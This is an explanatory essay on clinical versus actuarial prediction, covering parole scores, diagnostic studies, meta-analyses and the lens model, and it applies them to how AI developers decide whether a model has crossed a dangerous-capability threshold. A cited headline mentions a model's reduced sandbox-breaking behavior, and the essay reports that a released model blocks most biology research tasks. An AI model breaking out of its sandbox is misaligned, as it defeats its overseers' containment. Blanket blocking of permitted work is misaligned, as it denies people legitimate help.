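# Clinical versus actuarial judgment and rule-based determinations of AI capability

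## What the two methods are, and what an AI capability determination is

Psychologists have long studied whether clinical or actuarial judgment is the better way to turn the facts of a case into a prediction or diagnosis. In clinical judgment an expert weighs the facts mentally, while actuarial judgment applies a rule written beforehand. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Researchers have since compared them on parole violations, college grades, psychiatric diagnoses and bankruptcies, and the results mostly favor the rule. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) now face a similar choice of method when they finish a new model and must determine whether it can do something dangerous enough to call for stronger safeguards. They often use expert judgment.

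### A parole board and an AI developer

In the 1970s the United States Board of Parole used a points table to help decide when to release federal prisoners. *Federal Parole Guidelines* (Hoffman, 1975), a report from the Board's own research unit, explained where the points came from. The researchers used FBI records to follow 2,483 people for two years after they left federal prison in 1970. They counted a case as a success if the person received no new sentence of sixty days or more and did not go back to prison for violating parole. From more than sixty background facts, they picked nine that were associated with success among 902 of these people and combined them into a score from 0 to 11. They then tested the score on the remaining 1,581 people and found that 91.2 percent of those who scored 9 or more succeeded, compared with 55.4 percent of those who scored 3 or less.

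In one of Hoffman's examples, an applicant with a score of 6 was in prison for a $10,000 forgery, which the Board rated as moderately severe. The guidelines gave 16 to 20 months in custody for that severity and score. The applicant had served 12 months, so the Board set a new hearing for six months later.

An AI example comes from November 2026, when Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, released Claude Mythos 5.2 and had to decide whether it had reached a threshold called CB-2, which concerns help with developing novel biological or chemical weapons. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes from the system card, the document in which a developer describes its tests of a model. Teams of experts had worked with the model on two scenarios, one of them about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and graders had marked their reports. No report had ever scored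 above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. But the graders thought that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, and most participants (13 of 16 in one scenario, 14 of 16 in the other) said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. The card also described "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" by the model. Anthropic weighed this evidence and concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Thezvi agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have led to the opposite conclusion.

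### Two ways of reaching a conclusion

In a 1989 article in *Science*, "Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment", Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl gave the definitions that most later writers use. In the clinical method, the decision-maker combines the information in their head. In the actuarial method, the conclusion follows from the data without human judgment and rests only on relations established by observation between the data and the thing in question. The term "clinical" also applies outside clinics. A loan officer who reads a balance sheet and forms a view of the borrower is using clinical judgment, which writers on AI more often call holistic judgment.

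Dawes, Faust and Meehl call a procedure "actuarial" only if it meets two conditions. It must be automatic, so that the same data always lead to the same conclusion, and it must rest on observed relations between data and outcomes. People who argue for "rules" in general easily overlook the second condition. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, gives the example of a tax credit that depends on a hard cut-off in a person's income and expenses. The cut-off is a mechanical rule, because anyone who applies it correctly gets the same answer, but it was chosen by legislators and involves no statistical prediction.

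A procedure can also fail the other way round, by having a validated score but no fixed rule for turning it into a decision. Texas has a parole score too, with up to 10 points for a prisoner's past record and up to 9 for things that can change in prison, such as disciplinary conduct. According to the Texas Board of Pardons and Paroles' *Parole Guidelines*, the Board adopted a consultant's re-validation of the score in 2020. But the panels that vote on release have "complete discretion" under the Board rule printed in its *Parole Guidelines Annual Report FY 2025* (2026). In fiscal year 2025 they approved 78 percent of the prisoners at the most favorable guideline level and 8 percent of those at the least favorable, so the level clearly correlates with the decision but does not determine it.

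Parole decisions in Pennsylvania in the late 1970s had neither feature. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how an interviewer read the file, met the prisoner, rated the risk of future crime and made a recommendation, which the parole board followed in all but one of 743 cases.

| | Rests on observed relations between data and outcomes | Rests on someone's choice or opinion |
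|---|---|---|
| **Automatic** | Actuarial rule: the federal parole score of 0 to 11 | Mechanical but not actuarial: an income cut-off for a tax credit |
| **Left to a person** | Clinical judgment with statistics at hand: a Texas panel that sees a validated score and votes as it thinks fit | Clinical judgment: a Pennsylvania interviewer's rating of risk |

Real systems often fall into more than one of these cells. The federal score was actuarial, but the ranges of months that went with it were not. Hoffman explains that the ranges put the Board's customary policy into writing, and that nobody had derived them by comparing what happened to prisoners who served 16 months with what happened to those who served 24. The Board's representatives could also override the score's prediction in a particular case if they gave their reasons. The standard argument for allowing overrides is Meehl's broken-leg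 case, in which a professor goes to the movies on 90 percent of Fridays. A rule built on that record predicts that he will go this Friday, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg can see that the rule is wrong this time.

The difference between "mechanical" and "actuarial" matters in practice for AI. If a developer announces that any model scoring above 60 percent on a certain biology test counts as dangerous, that rule is mechanical. It is actuarial only if the threshold comes from evidence about what people managed to do with models above and below that score. The research literature does not always separate the two. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, reviewed 136 studies and counted as "mechanical" everything from optimized equations to a cutoff on a single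 variable, "perhaps arbitrarily chosen". A good result for mechanical prediction in their review therefore does not automatically apply to actuarial prediction, or vice versa.

### Collecting evidence and combining it

The dispute is only about how to combine evidence. Dawes and colleagues stress that "clinical" and "statistical" refer to ways of combining data, not to where the data come from. For example, a formula can include an interviewer's impression recorded as a number, and an expert can base a judgment on test scores.

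One of their examples is Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, in which pathologists rated biopsy slides on nine features that they thought relevant to the disease's severity. They also gave an overall rating of severity, which Einhorn compared with a formula that combined the nine ratings. Both methods depended on experts examining the slides, but they differed in whether the pathologists or the formula combined the ratings. A formula's inputs can be much more subjective than these. Grove and Meehl report on a 1941 scale for predicting how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock, and some of its thirty items were highly interpretive judgments about the patient's character.

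Even an apparently hard fact needs somebody to code it. By 2002 the federal parole score had shrunk to six items. Under the instructions in the U.S. Parole Commission's *Paroling, Recommitting, and Supervising Federal Prisoners* (2002), two burglaries followed by a single arrest for both count as one prior conviction, while three larcenies with an arrest after each count as three. On the item that combines age and prior commitments, a prisoner who was 26 or older at the time of the offense and had three or fewer prior commitments gets 3 points, and one who was 19 or younger gets none, whatever the record. Most of the care goes into coding the items, and adding up the points afterward is trivial.

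Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always clear where coding the inputs stops and combining them begins. They ask whether an overall "gestalt" impression is an input to a model or already an act of clinical integration. The same question applies to the feasibility grades in Anthropic's exercise. A rule could use a grade of 3 out of 10, but a grader has to combine many separate considerations to produce it. Deciding by rule would therefore still leave the experts with plenty to do, and quite a lot of judgment could re-enter through the grades.

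### What makes a comparison fair

Meehl set ground rules for comparing the two methods, and these determine how much any later study can prove. The most important is that the expert and the rule should work from the same data. If a doctor has examined the patient but the rule uses only the chart, the doctor may win because of the extra information rather than a better way of combining it. Experts often do have more information in practice, and Grove and Meehl accepted such studies because the bias favors the expert. If the rule still wins, the expert's loss can't be explained by a lack of data. They rejected studies in which each side had information that the other lacked. They also excluded comparisons in which the two methods judged different people, and some in which the experts could reserve judgment on hard cases while the rule had to give an answer for everyone.

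Meehl's other main ground rule was that a formula should get no credit for chance. Anyone who sifts sixty facts for the ones that fit a particular group will pick up some accidents of that group along with the real patterns, so the rule will look more accurate there than it is. One safeguard is to test the rule on fresh cases. Researchers could also meet the requirement, as Dawes and colleagues explain, by giving every item the same weight in advance, or by using a sample so large that the formula's stability was not in question. Among the 902 people whose records Hoffman and his colleagues used to build the federal parole score, the success rates of the best and worst bands lay 43 percentage points apart. Among 1,581 others the gap was 36 points, so the score still worked, but less well than the first group suggested. In a passage reproduced in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus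 Statistical Prediction*, Meehl concedes that several formulas in his review were not tested on fresh cases and had taken their weights from the same people whose outcomes they then "predicted". One crude index in his book that was tested on fresh cases had a validity coefficient (the correlation between predictions and outcomes, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one) of .62 in the original sample and .52 in 47 new cases.

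Recht adds that Meehl was concerned with questions that have a short list of possible answers, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend, but that he thought clinical expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

All of this requires an outcome, also called a criterion, which is a later fact used to check the prediction. Ideally, the people who made the predictions have no say in determining the outcome. In the electroshock study, a staff conference predicted how each patient would do, and a staff meeting later judged how each had done. Grove and Meehl suspect that the earlier opinions influenced the later judgments and made the psychiatrists look more accurate than they were.

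### Thresholds, determinations and the missing outcome

A capability threshold is a described level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will apply stronger safeguards. An example from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is a system that can give clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. The Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) contrasts capability thresholds with two alternatives. A compute threshold depends on how much computation went into training a model, which is easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. A risk threshold limits the estimated probability and size of the harm, as aviation regulators do with catastrophic failures per flight hour. The Forum considers risk thresholds the most direct of the three but, for now, very hard to apply to AI, so capability thresholds are the usual compromise.

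A capability determination is the decision that a particular model has or has not reached such a threshold. The Forum lists how to make this decision among its open questions. The threshold's wording can also change between determinations. For example, Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* includes an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

Developers draw on several kinds of evidence. The quickest to collect is a model's score on a fixed set of test questions, but a test can become saturated, with models scoring so high that it no longer separates those below the threshold from those above. If every recent model gets 97 or 98 percent, another 98 adds little information. An uplift trial is slower but more direct, because it compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, in a paper quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon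 meets DNA*, ask whether models let novices "perform better than with internet-only resources", and note that rising scores on biology tests leave this unclear. Anthropic's figure of 15 working days is also about uplift, but it is the graders' estimate of how the work would have gone without the model.

A rule-out is a conclusion that the model lacks a capability, but a negative result often supports only the weaker conclusion that the testers failed to elicit it. The expert teams who worked with Mythos 5.2 reported significant operational problems, some of which may have come from the software around the model rather than the model itself. To the extent that these problems lowered the scores, the scores are weaker evidence of what the model could do without them.

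The parole researchers could wait two years and look up who had gone back to prison. Their sample included people who left prison on mandatory release or at the end of a sentence, so they saw outcomes for more than just the prisoners a board had chosen to free. A capability determination usually can't be checked this way. If the developer decides that the model is dangerous, it adds safeguards, and if no attack follows, nobody can tell whether the safeguards worked or the model was never dangerous. Safeguards may be in place even if the developer decides that the model is not dangerous. Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, blocks most biology research tasks, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological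 weapons* reports that in September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". Nobody can now know what those scientists would have achieved if they had not been blocked.

A year without an attack after a finding of "not dangerous" also proves little. Few people try to build such weapons, and those who do can fail for reasons unrelated to the model. An uplift trial can partly stand in for the missing outcome because it records what people did, though the participants are volunteers rather than attackers and the task is a harmless substitute.

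The studies that favor rules over experts come from fields where outcomes could eventually be checked, which let researchers build the rules and score the experts. AI developers who judge capabilities holistically rely on the kind of judgment that did poorly in those studies, but they don't have such outcomes. Do the studies still count against their judgments?

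## Studies that set rules against experts on the same cases

In most of these studies, a researcher takes past cases with known outcomes, applies a rule to them, asks experts for their own predictions, and compares how often each was right. How much the comparison proves depends on what information the experts had and what the researcher accepted as a right answer.

### Burgess's parole score

The earliest comparison that Grove and Meehl know of is a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, published by the Illinois State Board of Parole. Burgess had the records of 3,000 parolees, 1,000 from each of three prisons, with 21 facts about each man, such as his age, his type of offense and whether he had held a job. He used expert opinion to class each fact as a good or bad sign, and a man's score was his number of good signs. Burgess fitted no weights to the data and the sample was large,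 so chance can't have affected the score much.

Recht reports that only one of the 68 men with 16 or more points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Most men scored in between, so splitting everyone at ten points represents the whole group more fairly. Prison psychiatrists had also classified each man as likely to violate parole, unlikely to violate it, or uncertain.

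| | Right about men called unlikely to violate | Right about men called likely to violate | Men left uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% | Some |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% | Some |
| Score, split at ten points | 86% | 51% | None |

In each column the score was about as good as the better of the two psychiatrists. It also produced a prediction for every man, including those the psychiatrists had found too hard to predict. Overall, the score did better than both psychiatrists, but only narrowly better than the second. Grove and Meehl instead report that three psychiatrists were slightly better than the score at predicting success and much worse at predicting failure. In both accounts, the psychiatrists did no better than the score at identifying future violators, although they had access to all 21 facts.

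### Diagnoses from test scores

Burgess's psychiatrists may have ignored some of the 21 facts, and nobody knows which. Lewis Goldberg's 1965 study avoided this problem because his judges saw only the test scores that went into the rule. They had to decide whether each psychiatric patient was neurotic or psychotic from scores on the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire that rates patients on a set of scales.

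Dawes, Faust and Meehl summarize Goldberg's study in their 1989 *Science* article. Goldberg began with a group of patients whose discharge diagnoses he knew, and looked for the combination of scales that best separated the neurotic from the psychotic. The best rule added three scales, subtracted two others, and classified the patient as psychotic if the result was 45 or more. He then tried the rule on 861 new profiles from seven hospitals and clinics, and had 29 judges read the same profiles. Some judges were beginners and others were psychologists with long experience of the test. The rule got 70 percent right, while the judges averaged 62 percent and the best of them got 67. Guessing at random would get 50 percent, so the rule beat chance by 20 points and the average judge beat it by 12. At three of the seven sites, the rule and the average judge did about equally well.

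Clinicians seldom find out whether a diagnosis was right, so Goldberg and his colleague Leonard Rorer tested whether feedback would help judges match the rule. They gave judges packets of practice profiles with the correct diagnosis on the back. After 4,000 practice judgments, none of the judges had reached the rule's 70 percent on the test cases.

The study's weak point is that it counted an answer as correct if it matched the hospital's discharge diagnosis, which was itself a clinical judgment. The rule therefore predicted other clinicians' conclusions better than the judges did. Whether it also detected psychosis better depends on how accurate those clinicians' diagnoses were.

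In 1984, Leli and Filskov studied the diagnosis of progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. They derived a rule from one group of patients and applied it to a new group, where it was right in 83 percent of cases. Experienced clinicians who worked from the same test results were right in 58 percent and inexperienced ones in 63 percent. Grove and Meehl likewise found across the literature that neither years of practice nor years of training made any real difference to how experts fared against rules.

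### When the experts had more information

Goldberg's judges never met the patients, but in other studies the experts had far more information than the rule did. In a 1943 study that Grove and Meehl describe, Theodore Sarbin had college counselors predict the grades of incoming freshmen. The counselors saw each student's aptitude score, high school record, interest inventory, personality scores, further aptitude tests and an eight-page form that covered siblings, hobbies and whether there was a quiet place to study at home, and then interviewed the student. An equation that used only the aptitude score and high school record predicted women's grades about as well as the counselors did and men's grades better, explaining an extra 8 percent of the variation in the men's grades.

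The parole interviewers in Pennsylvania, who had both the file and a meeting with the prisoner, did worse than the counselors. John Carroll and his colleagues followed the parolees for a year, and about a quarter failed on parole in that time. According to Dawes and colleagues, none of the interviewers' ratings correlated above .06 with failure. A formula that used the type of offense, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached .22. The interviewers did somewhat better on violence. Among parolees convicted of new crimes, their ratings of assaultive potential correlated .27 with the seriousness of the crime, but a yes-or-no record of past heroin use correlated .45.

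The study's design may partly explain why the interviewers did poorly. Their recommendations decided who got out, so the prisoners they thought most dangerous mostly stayed in prison and never entered the follow-up. But the board released about 85 percent of the prisoners, so the design probably doesn't explain all of it. The formula did better than the interviewers but was still a weak predictor, since a correlation of .22 accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in outcomes.

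Einhorn studied patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then always fatal. The outcome was how long they lived after diagnosis, which no clinician's opinion could affect. The pathologists' overall ratings of severity had almost no relation to survival. A formula that combined their nine separate ratings had a modest but statistically significant relation to it, even though the pathologists could see the whole slide. Dawes and colleagues point out that the ratings contained useful information that only the formula extracted.

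The electroshock scale of 1941, another formula built on clinicians' impressions, put about 81 percent of patients in the right outcome category, while the psychiatric staff put about 45 percent in the right one. These figures cover all 343 patients in the table that Grove and Meehl reprint. Any bias in judging the outcomes probably favored the staff.

### Counting the studies

Anyone can pick single studies to suit an argument, so several teams have tried to collect them all and put their results on a common scale, which is called meta-analysis. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), by Grove, Zald and colleagues, is the best-known example. It covers studies published in English since the 1920s that predicted something about health or human behavior and gave accuracy figures for at least one human prediction and one mechanical prediction. Grove and Meehl, who described the project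 before it appeared in full, put the total at 136 studies with 617 separate comparisons. In most of the studies the experts had all the information used in the rule and more, and in none did the rule use information the experts lacked.

For each study, the team took the median difference in accuracy between rules and experts, and counted a win only if that difference reached a certain size. Grove and Meehl illustrate the size with an expert who is right 50 percent of the time and a rule that is right 60 percent, or with validity coefficients of .50 and .57. Recht puts the cut-off at about five percentage points. The discrepancy may come from the formula used to convert percentages to a common scale, which has two versions, one giving numbers twice as large as the other. In the 1996 count, rules won 64 studies, experts won 8, and the remaining 64 had differences too small to count as a win.

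The full paper gives ranges because the counts depend on the method of analysis. Rules did substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, and experts did in 6 to 16 percent. Rules were about 10 percent more accurate on average, so Leli and Filskov's 25-point gap is much larger than usual.

Later summaries tend to leave out the studies in which experts and rules tied. The online notebook entry *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) states that "there are no known cases where clinicians reliably out-perform actuarial methods". The word "reliably" makes this defensible, because Grove and Meehl looked for a common feature in the eight expert wins, such as a field or a type of expert, and found none. They attributed the wins to chance and to the experts' extra information. But a reader of the notebook entry alone would hardly guess that experts tied with the rules in about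 half of the studies. Meehl also understated the share of studies that experts won. In a preface that Pollock reproduces, he gave it as "not more than 5 percent", when 8 out of 136 is nearly 6.

Despite the ties, the overall result favors the rules. If the two methods were equally good and the differences were only noise, experts should have won about half of the 72 studies that had a winner. They won 8, and in most of those they had more information than the rule did.

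In 2006, Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a narrower meta-analysis of 67 studies, comparing predictions by mental health practitioners with those of statistical formulas. Grove and colleagues had accepted any mechanical procedure, so the 2006 result bears more directly on actuarial rules in the strict sense. In the most stringent set of 48 comparisons, the formulas were 13 percent more accurate. Recht gives the split as 52 percent for the formulas, 38 percent about equal and 10 percent for the clinicians.

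*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled studies of how well mechanical methods and holistic judgment predicted promotion, supervisors' ratings, performance in training and grades. Holistic judgment did consistently worse, even when the people judging knew the job and the organization well. The mechanical method was more than 50 percent better at predicting job performance, according to the part of the abstract that Decision Science News quotes. This figure refers to the validity coefficient, not the number of correct decisions, and means an increase such as from .30 to just over .45.

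Dawes had seen something similar in his own department at the University of Oregon. In a 1971 study, single facts such as an applicant's grade average predicted success in graduate school better than the admissions committee, which had much more information. A statistical cut-off would also have removed 55 percent of the applicants the committee rejected and none of those it accepted. Before relying on the cut-off, Dawes secretly passed on to his colleagues any applicant below it who seemed to have unusual strengths. As Dawes and colleagues tell it, nobody noticed, and nobody rated any of these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. This supports using the cut-off to save the committee's time, but it's weaker evidence that the cut-off was right about the applicants, because nobody learned how they would have done in graduate school.

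### Experts in medicine

Experts have their best record in medicine. Dawes and colleagues cite two studies from 1989 in which doctors did better than a rule. In one, a critical care fellow predicted better than APACHE-II, a score for intensive-care patients that combines physiological measurements with chronic illnesses. In the other, doctors made better diagnoses than a formula based on Bayes' theorem. The doctors in both studies had seen the patients and may have noticed signs that the rules did not include. However, a later version of the score, APACHE-III, was better than doctors at predicting who would leave the hospital alive.

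If the question is which method combines the same data better, it is reasonable to discount the doctors' wins on the grounds that the doctors had more information. But a hospital choosing between a doctor and a score should count that extra information, because it comes with the doctor.

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) collected 31 studies of 13 conditions, from blood clots to broken ankles. In each study, doctors and a rule judged the same patients at about the same point in their care, and an objective test then established who had the condition. The review accepted only rules that came from statistical analysis and that researchers had tested on a different population from the original one. It recorded how many patients each method declared free of the condition, and how many of those patients actually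 had it, rather than overall accuracy.

Forty-one comparisons tested a rule against doctors who judged without it. The rule missed a smaller share of diagnoses in 2, a similar share in 33 and a larger share in 6. (The review's abstract counts 46 because it includes five in which the doctors could also use the rule.) In both comparisons where the rule missed a smaller share, it did so by flagging more healthy people. It follows from the review's figures that the rule did better on one measure (missed diagnoses or healthy people flagged) without doing worse on the other in 7 comparisons, and the doctors did so in 14. In the other 20, the rule and the doctors either did similarly on both measures or each did better on one.

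Sanders and colleagues suspect that many of the differences come from the threshold each method used. Designers who want a rule to miss almost no sick people set its threshold low and accept that many healthy people will go for tests. A doctor's threshold is unstated and can vary from one patient to the next. A rule and a doctor could therefore be equally good at telling the sick from the healthy and still make different errors because their thresholds differ.

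These studies were of poor quality, and in 27 of the 31 the risk of bias was high or unclear in at least two respects. Researchers often applied the rules afterward, when they may have known who had the disease. This was the most common flaw, and it probably helped the rules. Other flaws probably helped the doctors. In one of the ankle studies, for example, the doctors probably knew that every patient would get an X-ray anyway, so they could safely say that a fracture was unlikely. In two of the three ankle studies, the rule looked less efficient than the doctors. But in a randomized trial in France, emergency doctors X-rayed 99.6 percent of patients without the rule and 79 percent with it.

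A newer review, *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), covers 41 studies of prognosis, meaning what will happen to a patient rather than what is wrong now. Of these studies, 39 had a high risk of bias. The review looked mainly at discrimination, the ability to give higher risks to patients who will have the event being predicted than to those who won't. On a scale where .5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, statistical models had a median of .73 and clinicians .71. Of 124 comparisons, 58 had no significant difference, 31 favored the model and 35 favored the clinicians.

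The models did better on calibration, which is how closely the stated risks match actual outcomes, but only four studies compared the two methods on this. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about twenty of every hundred patients given a 20 percent risk of dying will die. A doctor can rank patients correctly and still be badly wrong about how many will die.

| Review | Comparisons counted | Rule better | About equal | Expert better |
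|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grove and Meehl: health and behavior | 136 studies | 47% | 47% | 6% |
| Ægisdóttir and colleagues: mental health | 48 comparisons | 52% | 38% | 10% |
| Sanders and colleagues: medical diagnosis, missed cases only | 41 comparisons | 5% | 80% | 15% |
| Colunga-Lozano and colleagues: medical prognosis, discrimination only | 124 comparisons | 25% | 47% | 28% |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing, but the medical ones are hard to reconcile with the view that no field favors experts. The medical results may differ partly because 27 of the 31 diagnostic studies appeared in 1999 or later, after Grove and Meehl had made their count, and probably also because doctors get extra information from examining patients. The claim that rules nearly always match or beat experts is well supported for psychology, parole and hiring, but much less so for doctors who see the patient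 in person.

### Limits of the design

Grove and Meehl thought it fair to count a tie as a win for the rule, because a rule usually costs less than an expert. That makes sense for a parole board that already has a score and fills in the same form for every prisoner, but less so where nobody has built a rule yet, since someone would first have to collect the cases and wait for the outcomes.

The notebook entry *Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* raises the possibility that the experiments may have been too artificial. Clinicians may not know which signs they respond to, so a study built around the signs they list could leave out what they do best. A better test would compare clinicians' ordinary judgments on a representative sample of real cases with the rule's predictions. Some well-known studies don't meet this standard. In 1976 Robert Libby gave loan officers financial information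 about 60 firms, half of which went bankrupt within three years, surely a much higher proportion than a bank would normally see. Dawes and colleagues report that the officers were right about 74 percent of the firms, compared with 82 percent for a statistical method. But artificial tasks can't fully explain the experts' poor results, because the Pennsylvania interviewers were making real decisions about real prisoners, and their ratings hardly predicted anything.

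A more serious limit is that these reviews include only problems for which somebody has recorded the outcomes and has enough similar cases to build a rule, or at least test one. Burgess had 3,000 parolees and Goldberg had 861 profiles. Nobody can run such a study on a decision that comes up only once, or on one whose outcome never becomes known. Experts may be better or worse at those decisions than at parole and diagnosis, and the studies provide no direct evidence either way.

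## Why rules win: consistency, weights and scoring by averages

The comparative studies show which method predicted better but not why, and the reason helps us judge whether the result will hold for a new kind of decision. Researchers have given three explanations. First, experts don't apply their own reasoning consistently from one case to the next. Second, the exact weights in a formula matter little, so even crude formulas do well. Third, scoring predictions by their average success is itself a choice that favors statistical rules.

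### The lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking through a lens. A judge can't see the outcome directly and has to infer it from cues, which are observable facts loosely related to it. The Brunswik Society (2025) gives the example of a 1955 study by Kenneth Hammond, in which ten clinical psychologists estimated the IQs of 78 patients from four features of their responses to Rorschach inkblots. The median correlation between the estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was .47.

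In 1964 Hammond and his colleagues worked out what such a correlation depends on. Their result, in the form that Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, took from the statistician Tucker, is the lens model equation:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

To use it, a researcher fits two linear formulas to the same cases. (A linear formula multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results.) One formula predicts the outcomes from the cues, and the other predicts the judge's answers from the cues. The symbols then have these meanings:

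- r is the judge's validity coefficient.
- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula that best predicts them. It measures how predictable the outcomes are from these cues.
- Rs is the correlation between the judge's answers and the formula that best imitates them. It measures how closely the judge sticks to one way of weighing the cues.
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. If the judge gives every cue the right relative weight, G is 1.
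- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained. It is above zero if the judge knows something valid that the formulas miss, such as a telling combination of cues or a fact that isn't among the cues at all.

Suppose that even the best linear formula predicts only moderately well (Re is .5). The judge weighs the cues almost correctly (G is .9) but inconsistently from case to case (Rs is .7), and knows nothing useful beyond them (C is 0). The judge's validity is then .9 × .5 × .7, or about .32. A formula that imitates the judge has the same slightly wrong weights but applies them identically every time, so its Rs is 1 and its validity is .9 × .5, or .45. Most of the judge's shortfall from .5 therefore comes from inconsistency, and only .05 of it comes from wrong weights.

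A low Rs isn't always a fault, because a judge may depart from the formula for good reasons, which the second half of the equation accounts for. With these numbers the two square roots multiply to about .62, so the judge needs a C of about .22 to make up the .135 gap and match the imitation. Below that, the judge's departures from the formula do more harm than good, even if some of them are good.

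### A formula that imitates the judge

Goldberg modeled the 29 judges from his 1965 study of psychotic and neurotic patients. For each judge, he fitted a linear formula to the judge's own ratings, with the eleven scale scores as cues. He did not use the patients' actual diagnoses to build the models. When he compared the models with those diagnoses, their average validity was .31, against .28 for the judges. Twenty-five of the 29 models were more accurate than the judge they were fitted to, and no judge was much better than his model.

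Goldberg's explanation was that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, tiredness and distraction lead the same person to rate the same profile differently on different occasions, and these random errors can only lower accuracy. The model leaves out both these errors and any real insight that doesn't fit a linear formula, so it beats the judge only when the errors lower accuracy more than the insight raises it. For the typical judge G was .68, Re .46, Rs .77 and C .08. According to the equation, inconsistency lowered this judge's accuracy by about .07 and knowledge outside the formula raised it by between .04 and .05, which is why the models' advantage was so small. At one of the seven sites, where C was .19, the typical judge beat the model, .20 to .13.

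Goldberg also built each model on part of the sample and tested it on the rest. Of the models built on a seventh of the profiles (123), 79 percent still beat their judges, as did 72 percent of those built on a tenth (86).

The method is attractive because it needs no outcome data. Goldberg imagines a psychologist at a suicide prevention center who rates callers' risk but only occasionally learns what became of them. Nobody could fit a formula to the outcomes, but they could fit one to the psychologist's past ratings. Goldberg thought it reasonable to assume that models would beat judges there too, since they did so where he could check. But in a passage he quotes, Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser warned that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a formula built from their decisions will also give it the wrong weight. Without outcomes, nobody can tell whether a model's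 G is .9 or .2.

Averaging several judges' ratings is another way to remove random error. The average rating of all 29 clinicians had a validity of .35, better than the typical judge or the typical model, and a formula built to imitate this average did slightly worse, at .33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency (Rs was .89), so the formula had little left to remove. Pooling takes a lot of experts' time because every judge has to rate every case. Goldberg suggested that where that time is scarce, an organization could use a model of the pooled judgment instead.

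*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) contains the largest collection of lens model results, covering 259 judgment tasks from 78 papers and almost 320,000 individual judgments. The judges' average validity was .55, and the estimated validity of the models of judges was .64. The average C was .05, far below the .22 in the worked example. This average is probably a little too low, because many papers on laboratory experiments didn't report C and Karelaia and Hogarth assumed it was zero in those cases. They calculated the models' validity from the equation rather than by testing the models on new cases.

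Karelaia and Hogarth's overall averages don't show the difference between experts and novices. C was .17 in the tasks with experts and .03 in those with novices. Putting each group's average figures into the equation gives roughly .54 for novices and .67 for their models, but .48 for experts and .50 for theirs. This calculation is rough, since the average of a product isn't the product of the averages, but it fits their own finding that models have a smaller advantage over experienced judges. The advantage is also smaller when judges have to work out the cues for themselves instead of receiving them as numbers. An expert who examines raw material probably notices things that the formula leaves out.

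Across the learning studies, Karelaia and Hogarth found no evidence that telling people the outcome of each case improved their performance, which may also explain why practice with feedback failed to bring Goldberg's judges up to the level of the rule. People did improve when they were given information about the task itself, such as how strongly each cue is related to the outcome.

In 1979, Dawes knew of one published exception, Libby's study of loan officers predicting bankruptcies. Models of the officers classified 72 percent of the firms correctly, slightly but significantly below the officers' own 74 percent. Goldberg then noticed that several of the financial ratios had very skewed distributions, which work poorly in a linear formula. Rescaling them reversed the result. In Libby's analysis, 77 percent of the officers had beaten their models, but after the rescaling, 72 percent of the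 models beat their officers.

### Equal weights and random weights

These results seemed to mean that experts know the right principles and merely apply them unevenly. Dawes and Corrigan tested this in 1974 with formulas that contained no expert knowledge of the weights at all. For five prediction problems they put all the cues on a common scale, decided in advance whether each cue counted for or against the outcome, and drew the size of each weight at random. They did this 10,000 times per problem. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reports the average validity coefficients:

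| What was predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| The same grades, judged by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
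| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | – |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights in most rows, and equal weights did better than both in every row. The judges' sense of how much each cue matters therefore added little once the sign of each weight was known. In the lens model, almost any weights with the right signs will produce a fairly high G.

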